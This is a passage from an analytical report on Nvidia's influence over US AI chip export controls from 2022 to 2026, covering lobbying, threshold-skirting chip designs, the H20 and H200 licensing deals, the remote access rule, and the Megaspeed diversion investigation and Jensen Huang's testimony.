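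Trump's relationship with Nvidia's Jensen Huang goes beyond export rules. In September 2026, Trump phoned Huang from the stage of a technology conference in Los Angeles, according to The News International's *Why Trump trusts Jensen Huang over AI safety warnings* (2026). Two days before Nvidia announced Huang's resignation that November, Trump called and urged him to fight for his job, according to a New York Times report relayed in Barber's *What Trump Did After the Nvidia Warnings* (2026). Huang soon returned, and The Information's *How Trump Put Jensen Huang Back in Charge of Nvidia* says Trump created the conditions for his return.

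Nvidia has also hired people who know Congress. Legis1 counted five in-house lobbyists in 2025. Turner's count, which rose from four in 2022 to 34, presumably includes people at outside firms. Among the in-house lobbyists, David Shahoulian had been chief counsel of a House Judiciary subcommittee, and Flynn Rico-Johnson came from the office of Senator Amy Klobuchar, a leading voice on technology and antitrust. Others had lobbied for Intel or the Semiconductor Industry Association. Their careers suggest that Nvidia was paying for familiarity with Congress and the chip industry, but they aren't evidence of a revolving door between Nvidia and BIS.

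Barber also reports that Nvidia pledged $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project, about five times its disclosed lobbying spending for 2025. Research on campaign contributions is little help in judging such a gift. Ansolabehere and colleagues found that contributions rarely changed votes, but they studied donations to legislators, which the law capped at a few thousand dollars. A pledge of this size to a project the president cares about could work differently. There is no direct evidence that Nvidia got a decision in return.

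Technical advice is harder to trace. Zafar notes that Nvidia's report for the first quarter of 2025 listed amendments to BIS's regulations and the 2018 Act's provisions on integrated circuits among its lobbying topics. The company lobbied on the detail of the rules, but firms don't have to disclose what they asked for. The disclosure law covers contacts with senior and political officials but not with most career staff, so an Nvidia engineer could explain to a BIS engineer what a proposed bandwidth limit would do to a data center without either having to report the conversation.

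### Designing a chip to fit the rule

Nvidia can also respond to a rule without lobbying anyone, by designing a chip that falls under the limit. In October 2022, BIS restricted chips that reached two thresholds at once, 4,800 on the measure now known as TPP and 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both, with a TPP of 4,992 and a data exchange rate of 600. Nvidia then released the A800 for China, a version of the A100 with the rate cut to 400. It made the H800 from the H100 in the same way, cutting the rate from 900 to 400 and leaving the TPP at 15,832, more than three times the threshold. The slower links were a real handicap when many chips trained a model together, but each chip calculated as fast as the restricted version.

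BIS removed the data exchange test in October 2023, which brought both chips under control. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, about 1% below a new threshold of 2,400. BIS had also limited performance density. Nvidia made the H20 from the same large piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimeters, so its density was

2,368 / 814 = 2.9

and the limit for a chip of its speed was 3.2. There was no limit on memory bandwidth, and Nvidia gave the H20 more of it than the H100 had.

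Designing a chip to stay under BIS's export thresholds is compliance, and BIS publishes those thresholds so that companies can comply. But it also gives the company some influence over what a rule achieves. Nvidia decides which capabilities to cut and which to keep, and it knows better than BIS how much an unregulated feature is worth to a customer. BIS then needs months to write a new rule, and the company sells the chip in the meantime.

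Banning a chip already in production costs its designer more than banning one that nobody has built, and the company can cite that loss to officials when they consider the next rule. When the government required a license for the H20, Nvidia could not ship $2.5 billion of products in one quarter and expected to miss $8 billion of sales in the next, according to Zafar. It warned investors that it might "be unable to create a competitive product for China's data center market" that the government would approve. Nvidia therefore had good reason to find out what officials would accept before settling on another design.

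### Is Nvidia the most powerful lobbyist?

Nvidia spent $1.25 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, while Meta spent $5.99 million, nearly five times as much, according to Stan. Oracle spent $2 million, and Anthropic, which supports strict chip controls, spent $1.97 million. The seven largest technology companies spent $21.25 million together, and the five besides Meta and Nvidia (Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Tesla) averaged $2.8 million each. At its sales rate in the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia takes in $1.25 million about every minute and a half, so it could afford to spend far more on lobbying.

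The case for calling Nvidia unusually powerful rests on its access to the president and the commerce secretary. They can make or block most chip export decisions, so a company that can reach both has less need for a large lobbying budget. Meta has to influence hundreds of legislators and many agencies on privacy, child safety and antitrust, while Nvidia's most valuable request is narrower and needs fewer people to agree.

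Access of this kind depends on who is in office and what they want. In December 2024, when an interviewer asked about the latest export restrictions, Huang said "interactions with the administration have been great", according to Fortune. The next month, the Biden administration issued a rule that limited Nvidia's chip sales to most of the world.

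## How were the US chip controls tightened and loosened from 2022 to 2026?

The Biden administration kept tightening the chip controls from 2022 until its last days in office. The second Trump administration has both tightened and loosened them, and it reversed itself on one chip within three months. Nvidia objected to most of the restrictions and gave dollar figures for the effects of several in its securities filings.

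### The Biden rules

Until August 2022, Nvidia could sell its best data center chips to most Chinese companies without a license. That month the government told the company by letter that it needed a license to ship the A100 and H100 to China and Russia, because military users might obtain them. Nvidia warned investors that about $400 million of sales that quarter were at risk. In October 2022, BIS issued a general rule with a presumption of denial for any chip that reached its thresholds for processing performance and data exchange. BIS argued that China was using advanced computing to design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own people. Nvidia responded to the rule with the A800 and H800, which stayed just within its limits.

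The US extended its controls to more chips and more countries in 2023. Nvidia's filing for the quarter that ended on July 26, 2026 gives a chronology. A second letter, in July 2023, required licenses for some A100 and H100 sales outside China, including in parts of the Middle East. The October 2023 rule added the A800, the H800 and a gaming card, the RTX 4090. It required licenses for sales to dozens more countries, among them Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It also applied to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, so a Chinese firm could no longer avoid the rule by buying through a foreign subsidiary.

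BIS presented the 2023 rule as a way to close loopholes. China and the other affected countries had accounted for 20% to 25% of Nvidia's data center revenue, but the company told investors it expected no meaningful near-term effect because customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could make. This matters when judging a chipmaker's prediction of what a control will cost, because while supply is short, the company can sell most of the blocked chips to other buyers.

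In December 2024, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China. In January 2025, it told foundries to presume that an advanced chip was a controlled AI chip unless they had good evidence otherwise. That month it also published the AI Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious of the controls and the one Nvidia fought hardest.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a license for AI chips almost everywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination. The United States and 18 close allies could buy freely. China and other countries under a US arms embargo would get nothing. Most countries fell into a middle tier, where each could import a total of 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027 without special arrangements. Since an H100 has a TPP of 15,832, that allowance works out as

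790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 50,000 H100s

The rule also controlled the weights, or learned numbers, of the most advanced AI models. The Biden administration wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries and to keep the largest AI data centers in the United States and allied countries.

Nvidia publicly called the rule misguided and said it would harm innovation and growth. In later filings, the company complained that the rule would have relegated most countries to "Tier 2" under a complex and burdensome licensing scheme. Several governments in the middle tier also objected. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

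But BIS didn't formally repeal the rule until November 2026. For the 18 months before that, exporters had to rely on a press announcement instead of a regulation, and the promised replacement had not appeared. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters had to work out which parts of the rule still applied, because some repeated older guidance that BIS still seemed to support.

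### The H20, restricted and released

Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just under the October 2023 limits, so it could sell the chip in China without a license. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a license, as did any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its speed of data exchange with other chips, or a combination of the two. Memory bandwidth was the H20's main strength. Nvidia said the government had cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

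The letter came near the end of a quarter in which Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s. The Decoder reports that the company wrote off another $4.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments, and that its adjusted gross margin was 61% when it would otherwise have been 71.3%. Huang gave up on Hopper, the chip family that includes the H20, H100 and H200, saying, "We cannot reduce Hopper further to comply."

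In July 2025, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licenses for the H20 after all. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in a television interview that the United States wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology. He also linked the decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare earth magnets. The H20's performance hadn't changed since April, so the reversal reflected a new view of either the risk or what the United States could get in return.

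In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales, as Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat* reported. He said he had first asked for 20%. AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip. When Nvidia published its results later that month, the government still had not issued a regulation requiring the payment. Nvidia forecast $54 billion in revenue for the following quarter, assuming none from the H20.

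That caution was justified, because by November 2025 Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from licensed H20s, according to Game Industry Library (2025). The US government's 15% share would be about $7.5 million. Nvidia blames the low sales on restrictions by the Chinese government, which had publicly questioned whether the H20 contained hidden vulnerabilities. Nvidia says those questions followed proposals in the US Congress to require tracking features in chips. Nvidia denied that the H20 had any such features, but the suspicion discouraged customers.

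Chinese regulators also used Nvidia's compliance with US rules against it. They had approved its purchase of the networking company Mellanox on condition that it treat Chinese customers fairly. In September 2025 they reached a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken this condition by offering China degraded products, as the US rules required.

### The affiliates rule and the trade truce

On September 30, 2025, BIS published a rule that affected many industries besides chips. The Entity List had applied only to the organizations it named, so a listed company could avoid the restrictions by using an unlisted subsidiary until BIS found the subsidiary and added it. The affiliates rule automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed organizations. Exporters would have had to investigate who owned their customers, but BIS would no longer have had to find and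 list each new shell company.

The affiliates rule lasted about six weeks. China announced sweeping controls on rare earth exports in October 2025, and Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce at the end of the month. Each side suspended some of its measures for a year, and BIS suspended the rule from November 10.

The suspension would have ended on November 9, 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the date to January 10, 2027. Its background section gives no reason, but Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, reported in the state newspaper Global Times that the two governments had held a video call on trade three days earlier. China also extended its own suspensions by two months, including those of export controls on 16 American organizations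 and sanctions on 11 companies. Unless the two governments agree on another extension, the affiliates rule will come back into force in January 2027.

This episode had little to do with Nvidia's sales and can be explained without lobbying by a chipmaker. It also set a precedent by trading a control written to stop evasion for rare earths and lower port fees, after officials had long insisted that export controls were a security matter and not for trade negotiators.

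### The decision to sell the H200

The H200 was well above the October 2023 limits, so any application to sell it in China faced a presumption of denial. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government, according to JD Supra. He said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Kessler, the head of BIS, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

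Huang had pushed for such sales for years and kept doing so afterward. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implemented the decision with a rule that was published and took effect on January 15, 2026. The rule moved chips below its limits on total processing performance (21,000) and memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes per second) to case-by-case review, provided that the exporter met a list of conditions, but it didn't approve any sales. BIS expected about 100 more license applications a year as a result.

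The conditions are stricter in some ways than the headlines suggested, and the most important is the cap on volume:

chips exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × chips shipped to customers in the United States

The comparison covers a single product and counts American sales from the chip's launch to the date of the application. The regulation measures TPP instead of chips, but for a single product the ratio is the same. A chip that has sold well in the United States for years therefore has a large allowance for China, even if American buyers have mostly switched to newer models. Exporting a million H200s to China would require two million American sales.

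The cap also makes it harder for Nvidia to sell a chip designed only for China, as it did with the H20. In the rule's summary, BIS limits the new policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, but the amended regulation contains no such condition. The cap has a similar effect because it limits sales to China to half of a chip's American sales, so Nvidia would first have to find American buyers for a chip designed for China.

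The American laboratory that tests samples from each shipment has to confirm the chip's processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and speed of data exchange. It can't own a stake in the exporter or the buyer, and BIS can disqualify it at any time, for any reason. Testing makes it harder to ship a more powerful chip under the H200's name, but the laboratory can't tell who will use the chip in China.

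Eligibility for case-by-case review depends on where a chip ships from as well as its performance, and only exports from the United States qualify. If Nvidia shipped H200s to China directly from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them, the presumption of denial would still apply. It would also apply to a sale to a Chinese company's data center in another country. Alibaba therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Hangzhou than for one in Malaysia. That seems backward if the aim is to keep the chips out of China, but it makes more sense if BIS wanted every chip to pass through an American laboratory and customs office.

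BIS also said the conditions are meant to stop China from gaining more advanced computing power than the United States has or can supply, where that would harm American security. That standard is much easier to meet than the aim of the 2022 rule, which was meant to keep the most advanced chips away from China altogether.

### Can the government take a share of export revenue?

The government collects the 25% as a tariff, which the January 2026 rule doesn't mention. It imposed the tariff separately under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Each H200 has to enter the United States for testing, so Nvidia owes the tariff when the chip arrives from Taiwan, even though the chip will soon leave again. Nvidia said in its filing that it has been unable to pass any of the cost on to its customers.

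A more direct arrangement, like the 15% share for the H20, raises a problem under the Constitution, which forbids Congress to tax goods "exported from any State". The Supreme Court applied this clause strictly in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), when it struck down a harbor tax that exporters paid as a percentage of their cargo's value. The government had defended the tax as a fee for using the ports, but the Court held that a fee must roughly match the services an exporter receives, and a percentage of value doesn't. A percentage of Nvidia's revenue would probably fail the same test.

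The government could argue that Nvidia agreed to pay, and that since nobody has a right to an export license, the payment might be part of a bargain rather than a tax. But this argument would let the government tax any export by first requiring a license and then selling it. The government could also argue that H20s went from Taiwan to China without entering the United States, so they may not have been "exported from any State". That could be its best argument for the H20, but it wouldn't help with the H200, which does leave from the United States.

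Taking a share of sales in return for a license also raises a problem under the Export Control Reform Act, which forbids BIS to charge a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. Officials could claim that a share of later sales is not a fee for considering the application. That reading would leave the ban with little purpose, because BIS could charge $500 million for approving a license even though it could not charge $50 for processing the application.

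The tariff would be harder to challenge successfully than the H20 arrangement, because the Constitution allows taxes on imports and courts usually give presidents broad discretion under Section 232. A challenger could still argue that the tariff is effectively an export tax, since it is payable only because the government requires the chips to pass through the United States. They could also question how a chip threatens American security by spending a short time in an American laboratory.

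The tariff may never be challenged in court. Nvidia pays it and would have the clearest right to sue, but the company also needs licenses from the government it would be suing. People who oppose any sale of the chips to China would struggle to show that the tariff harms them.

### What reached China

Washington began granting H200 licenses in February 2026, according to Nvidia's filing, but the company had sold none of the chips in China by late that month. China was again the main obstacle. When BIS released the rule, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, had said China was "rejecting" the H200. In the half of its fiscal year that ended in July, Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for H200s and related purchase commitments that it no longer expected to need.

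Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that Washington had extended licenses to more buyers over the summer, but that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July. Sales of Hopper chips to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89.0 billion in data center revenue in the quarter ending July 26. In August, Beijing approved its first imports, for ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing, like Washington, reviewed these case by case, and that it required each company to keep most of its American allowance, which was reportedly up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

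These two sets of conditions are hard to meet together. The United States favors sales to users in China and still presumes denial for Chinese companies' data centers abroad, while Beijing wants most of the chips kept off the mainland. Hong Kong satisfies both governments because it is off the mainland but US export rules treat it as part of China. That may help explain why about 600,000 H200s were in storage there in early November, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

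Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, by far its best result under either licensing program. It is hard to square this with the number of chips in Hong Kong. If all 600,000 were part of those sales, they would have cost $4,000 each, when an H200 normally sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Reuters also reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. If all ten buyers approved by Washington had done so, the average price would be

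$2.4 billion / 100,000 = $24,000

which is much more plausible. Most of the chips in Hong Kong were therefore probably not in Nvidia's sales figure. Nvidia may not have recorded them as sold yet, some may have arrived by another route, or the estimate may simply be too high.

On November 17, Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia had stopped these shipments. She didn't explain why or say whether they would resume. The tariff alone probably wasn't the reason. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so if the H200 earns the average margin and the tariff applies to the full price, Nvidia would still keep about 50% of the price before its other expenses. Technopolis News interprets the halt as a decision to avoid provoking Washington further. But Nvidia also had a commercial reason not to send more chips, since hundreds of thousands were already waiting in Hong Kong.

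Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that China is reluctant to import Nvidia's chips because it would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better American hardware. Chinese AI companies want the American chips, so the government has let in enough to help its largest developers without giving up the protected market that its chipmakers need.

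The $2.4 billion was only about 2% of Nvidia's data center revenue for the quarter. But even 100,000 H200s are a substantial addition for China's AI companies, equal in total processing performance (TPP) to about 670,000 H20s.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

The day before Kress's announcement, BIS released its strictest new control since Trump returned to office. The earlier rules mostly covered where a chip went and who bought it, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in someone else's data center in a third country. BIS now maintains that some of those arrangements were already illegal, a claim Morrison Foerster calls "contestable".

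Under the rule, which took effect on November 19, an exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is a combined 12 million TPP, so it corresponds to

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s

Data centers that share work as a single system count together, so a cloud company can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large customer among several buildings. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold must get a license within 90 days, or by mid-February 2027, to continue. A large Chinese company that has lawfully received 10,000 H200s in China under the January rule still can't rent 1,000 in Malaysia unless someone gets a license.

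BIS also began requiring licenses for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considered diversion likely there. Shipments to American companies' own facilities in those countries are exempt, but exporters have to report them. In the same document, BIS finally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The public can comment on the new rule until January 19, 2027, but it applies in the meantime.

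The rule's stated purpose is to stop Chinese companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes its own rules and has the technical staff to do so, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing this one. This wording fits Caputo and Curi's report that Lutnick had stalled curbs on Nvidia's sales, since other parts of the administration may have decided to bypass him.

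Nvidia has much more at stake with this rule than it did with the H200. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion over the next year, according to Technopolis News. That would be 10% to 14% of the total at the rate of its latest quarter, and several times what the H200 would bring in over a year even if every quarter matched Nvidia's best in China. Kress expected demand for newer chips to make up the loss. Nvidia made the same argument about the October 2023 rule, and was right.

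Nvidia's public tone also changed after Huang resigned as chief executive. Within a week, it set up a board committee on national security policy and export controls. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Harvey Jones, its new chair, said the board recognized that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace". It is too early to tell whether the company's position has changed too.

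The table labels each decision as tighter or looser based on what it formally allowed. The two decisions to license chips for China count as looser, although Beijing kept out most of the chips they covered.

| Date | Decision | Direction | Money at stake for Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2022 | Licenses for the A100 and H100, then for all chips above set thresholds | Tighter | About $400 million in one quarter |
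| July 2023 | Licenses for some sales in the Middle East and elsewhere | Tighter | – |
| October 2023 | New thresholds, more countries, Chinese-owned companies abroad | Tighter | Affected countries supplied 20–25% of data center revenue |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory for China | Tighter | – |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule and stricter checks by foundries | Tighter | – |
| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20 | Tighter | $4.5 billion charge |
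| May 2025 | BIS announces that it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser | – |
| July–August 2025 | H20 licenses, with 15% of revenue for the government | Looser | About $50 million in sales by November 2025 |
| September 2025 | Affiliates rule | Tighter | – |
| November 2025 | One-year suspension of the affiliates rule | Looser | – |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200, with a 25% tariff | Looser | $2.4 billion in sales in the best quarter |
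| November 9, 2026 | Suspension of the affiliates rule extended to January 10, 2027 | Looser | – |
| November 19, 2026 | Remote access rule and licenses for five more countries | Tighter | $44–62 billion over a year (Jefferies' estimate) |

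## Can the firm that sells the chips be relied on to police its buyers?

Export rules only work if someone notices diversion, the officials' term for an approved buyer passing chips on to a forbidden one. Customs officers can check a shipment's paperwork, but it will name the approved buyer. Diversion happens after the sale, usually in another country, and Nvidia is often better placed than the government to notice it.

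Nvidia's chips have serial numbers, and the company knows which customer or server maker received them. Customers also contact Nvidia for repairs and technical help. A buyer of 10,000 chips needs a building with enough power to run them, and Nvidia's sales staff can ask to see it. But Nvidia's information is incomplete, because many chips pass through server makers and resellers. Jensen Huang told senators in December 2026 that Nvidia cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

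BIS enforces export controls on every kind of commercial good with far fewer resources than Nvidia has. In 2024 it had fewer than 600 employees and about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Its budget for fiscal 2026 was about $235 million, and Nvidia takes in that much about every four and a half hours at its latest sales rate. BIS therefore relies on sellers to screen their customers and keep records that its investigators can request.

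The law gives sellers some reason to check their buyers. An exporter that knows its goods will go to a forbidden user needs a license, and knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability", as the law firm Dorsey (2025) explains. Officials can also infer knowledge if a company deliberately avoided the facts. But it is hard to prove what a company suspected, and a company that asks its customers few questions will leave less evidence of its suspicions.

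### Reasons to look and reasons not to

The maximum civil fine for an export violation is usually twice the value of the transaction. Suppose Nvidia has doubts about a buyer, and would earn its usual gross margin of about 75% on the sale. If it has no other customer for the chips, going ahead pays unless

chance of a fine × 2 × value of sale > 0.75 × value of sale

so the chance of a maximum fine would have to be above 37.5%. Actual fines can be much lower. In 2023, BIS fined the hard drive maker Seagate $300 million over more than $1.1 billion of sales to Huawei, or about 27% of the sales. At that rate, Nvidia would come out ahead even if BIS caught it every time.

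This calculation leaves out some strong reasons for Nvidia to be careful. Employees can go to prison for deliberate violations, and BIS can take away a company's right to export, though it would hesitate to do that to the main supplier of American AI developers. Most importantly, Nvidia has had more orders than it could fill for much of the time since 2023, and when other customers are waiting for the same chips, it loses very little revenue by turning away a questionable buyer.

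A smuggling scandal can also lead to stricter rules. Jefferies estimated how much revenue Nvidia might lose in a year under the remote access rule, and even the low end is more than nine times what the company's most controversial customer is thought to have spent on its hardware in total. Nvidia therefore has a large financial interest in preventing diversion, but less in discovering diversion that has already happened, because each case strengthens the argument for tighter controls. In 2025, while Congress was considering bills to track chips, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

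### The sales to Megaspeed

The customer was Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that began as part of a Chinese gaming business. It took its current name in March 2023 and imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates by November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). That made it the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. At the time, Nvidia needed a license to ship chips to Singapore or Malaysia only if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent was in China.

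Megaspeed's ownership therefore mattered, and it changed in 2023. The company first belonged to Huang Le Limited. Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed that year, is also known as Huang Le. In November, the month after BIS extended its controls to Chinese-owned companies abroad, a newly formed Singapore company called Swiftdata became the sole owner. The timing may be a coincidence. Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, testified that he remembered Megaspeed as a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner.

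The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). Huang testified that he learned that year of a US investigation. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look at some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centers, NPR reported. Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang.

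This sequence makes Huang's 2025 denial hard to defend. By his own account, he already knew the government was investigating one of his biggest customers in the region for diversion. He may have believed what he said, since an investigation isn't proof, but he had a specific reason to doubt it.

Nvidia's defense is that nobody in the government told it to stop. A spokesperson pointed out that Megaspeed was not on the Entity List or the subject of an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company that it needs a license for a particular customer. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company described its own block as voluntary. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has asked why the administration didn't share its concerns with Nvidia.

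Both sides have a point. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before BIS restricted the company. But it did so only after investigators had asked for its records, and at least five months after Huang knew of the investigation. If Megaspeed refused to show Nvidia some of its chips, Nvidia could have stopped sales until it did. Nvidia's block also covered only its own sales, so resellers with no reason for suspicion could still legally supply Megaspeed.

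### Who delayed the government's response?

Accounts differ on what happened to the investigation next. The New York Times and Bloomberg reported that Commerce paused it or handed it to the Justice Department after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted investigators in August 2025 and mentioned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS (吳, 2026, *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*). Commerce officials denied that senior officials had interfered or told investigators to share information with Nvidia (黃, 2026, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*). In their joint statement, the two departments presented the transfer as the normal next step after the visit to Megaspeed.

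If the press reports are accurate, Nvidia's access to senior officials affected an investigation as well as the rules. Huang repeatedly testified that he had relied on Teter, who also oversees Nvidia's lobbying, for export compliance, customer checks and government contacts, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

The administration also disagreed over whether to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. On November 13, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had favored listing it "for months, but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). He also asked, "Did Nvidia know their client?" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bessent says anyone at Nvidia should answer for chips reaching China*).

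Bessent's account is hard to reconcile with the published voting rules. The committee that decides on listings can add a company by majority vote. If Treasury took part, State, Defense and Treasury had three of the five votes and didn't need Commerce. Perhaps Treasury wasn't taking part, or nobody forced a vote. The chair, who comes from Commerce, may also be able to delay a listing in practice by not moving it forward.

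BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on November 23, after two weeks of press coverage. The six included Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had a financial arrangement with one of Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliates. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Alibaba denies that Apex diverted restricted chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Bot Mutiny found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed. Chips that stayed in Malaysia while a Chinese company rented them would not count as smuggled, and BIS had no clear license requirement for such rentals until its November 2026 rule.

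### Huang's departure, return and testimony

Jensen Huang had a personal relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of working with Chinese intelligence. He testified that he met her in late 2023 at a dinner Nvidia gave for new cloud customers (*An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, an edited transcript by Decoding Fox News, 2026). The House committee reports that they stayed in sporadic contact until a few months before his interview. They were therefore in contact throughout the period when Nvidia had to decide whether to keep selling to her company. When Senator Ruben Gallego said that Jensen Huang had never told Nvidia's board about the relationship, he didn't dispute it and replied that his lawyers considered telling the board unnecessary.

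This was a serious conflict of interest even if it never affected a sale, and there is no public evidence that it did. Huang denies giving her confidential information or suspecting her of spying, and Beijing denies the spying allegation. Gallego himself doubted that the relationship explained the sales, and accused Huang of wanting to keep Nvidia's share price high.

Huang was no longer chief executive by November 12, days after the relationship became public. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Nvidia reinstated him on November 23, the same day that BIS listed Megaspeed. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have administration officials reassure the board about Huang's return. It was strange for the administration to offer to help restore the executive who had overseen the sales while the government was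 investigating Nvidia's former customer.

In his prepared statement for House investigators on December 1, Huang said that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". He couldn't tell them how many chips Nvidia had sold Megaspeed, how Nvidia had checked the buyer or why it had stopped selling to it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) counts 138 uses of "I do not recall".

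Two days later, he admitted to the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He had also become more careful about Megaspeed. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he described only a past belief ("I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China") and promised that Nvidia would keep investigating. He still maintains that Nvidia has never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. That may be true, but what Nvidia believes about a customer depends on how thoroughly it has investigated.

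Huang also described changes at Nvidia in his testimony, including a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and the new board committee on export controls. These could help, especially if the compliance officer can stop a large sale without needing approval from the people who lobby for more exports. Senator Tim Scott, the banking committee's chairman, asked whether companies like Nvidia can be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

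Scott's committee will question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick next. Lutnick withdrew from a public hearing planned for December 10 and then agreed to a sworn, closed-door interview on December 17 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*). The committee has authorized a subpoena in case he doesn't appear. Scott has also asked Commerce for every "is informed" letter since the start of 2025, which should help show what the government told Nvidia and when.

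### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Grunewald and Fist (2025) published the best-known estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the Center for a New American Security. From press reports and other public evidence, they estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their sales, and nobody knows what share has been discovered. If all 140,000 chips were H100s, their total processing performance would equal that of about 940,000 H20s.

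The Financial Times took a different approach in July 2025. From sales contracts, company filings and interviews, it concluded that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Megaspeed's purchases give a rough price for converting that into a number of chips. It reportedly bought more than 136,000 graphics processors for $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026), or about

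$4.7 billion / 136,000 ≈ $35,000

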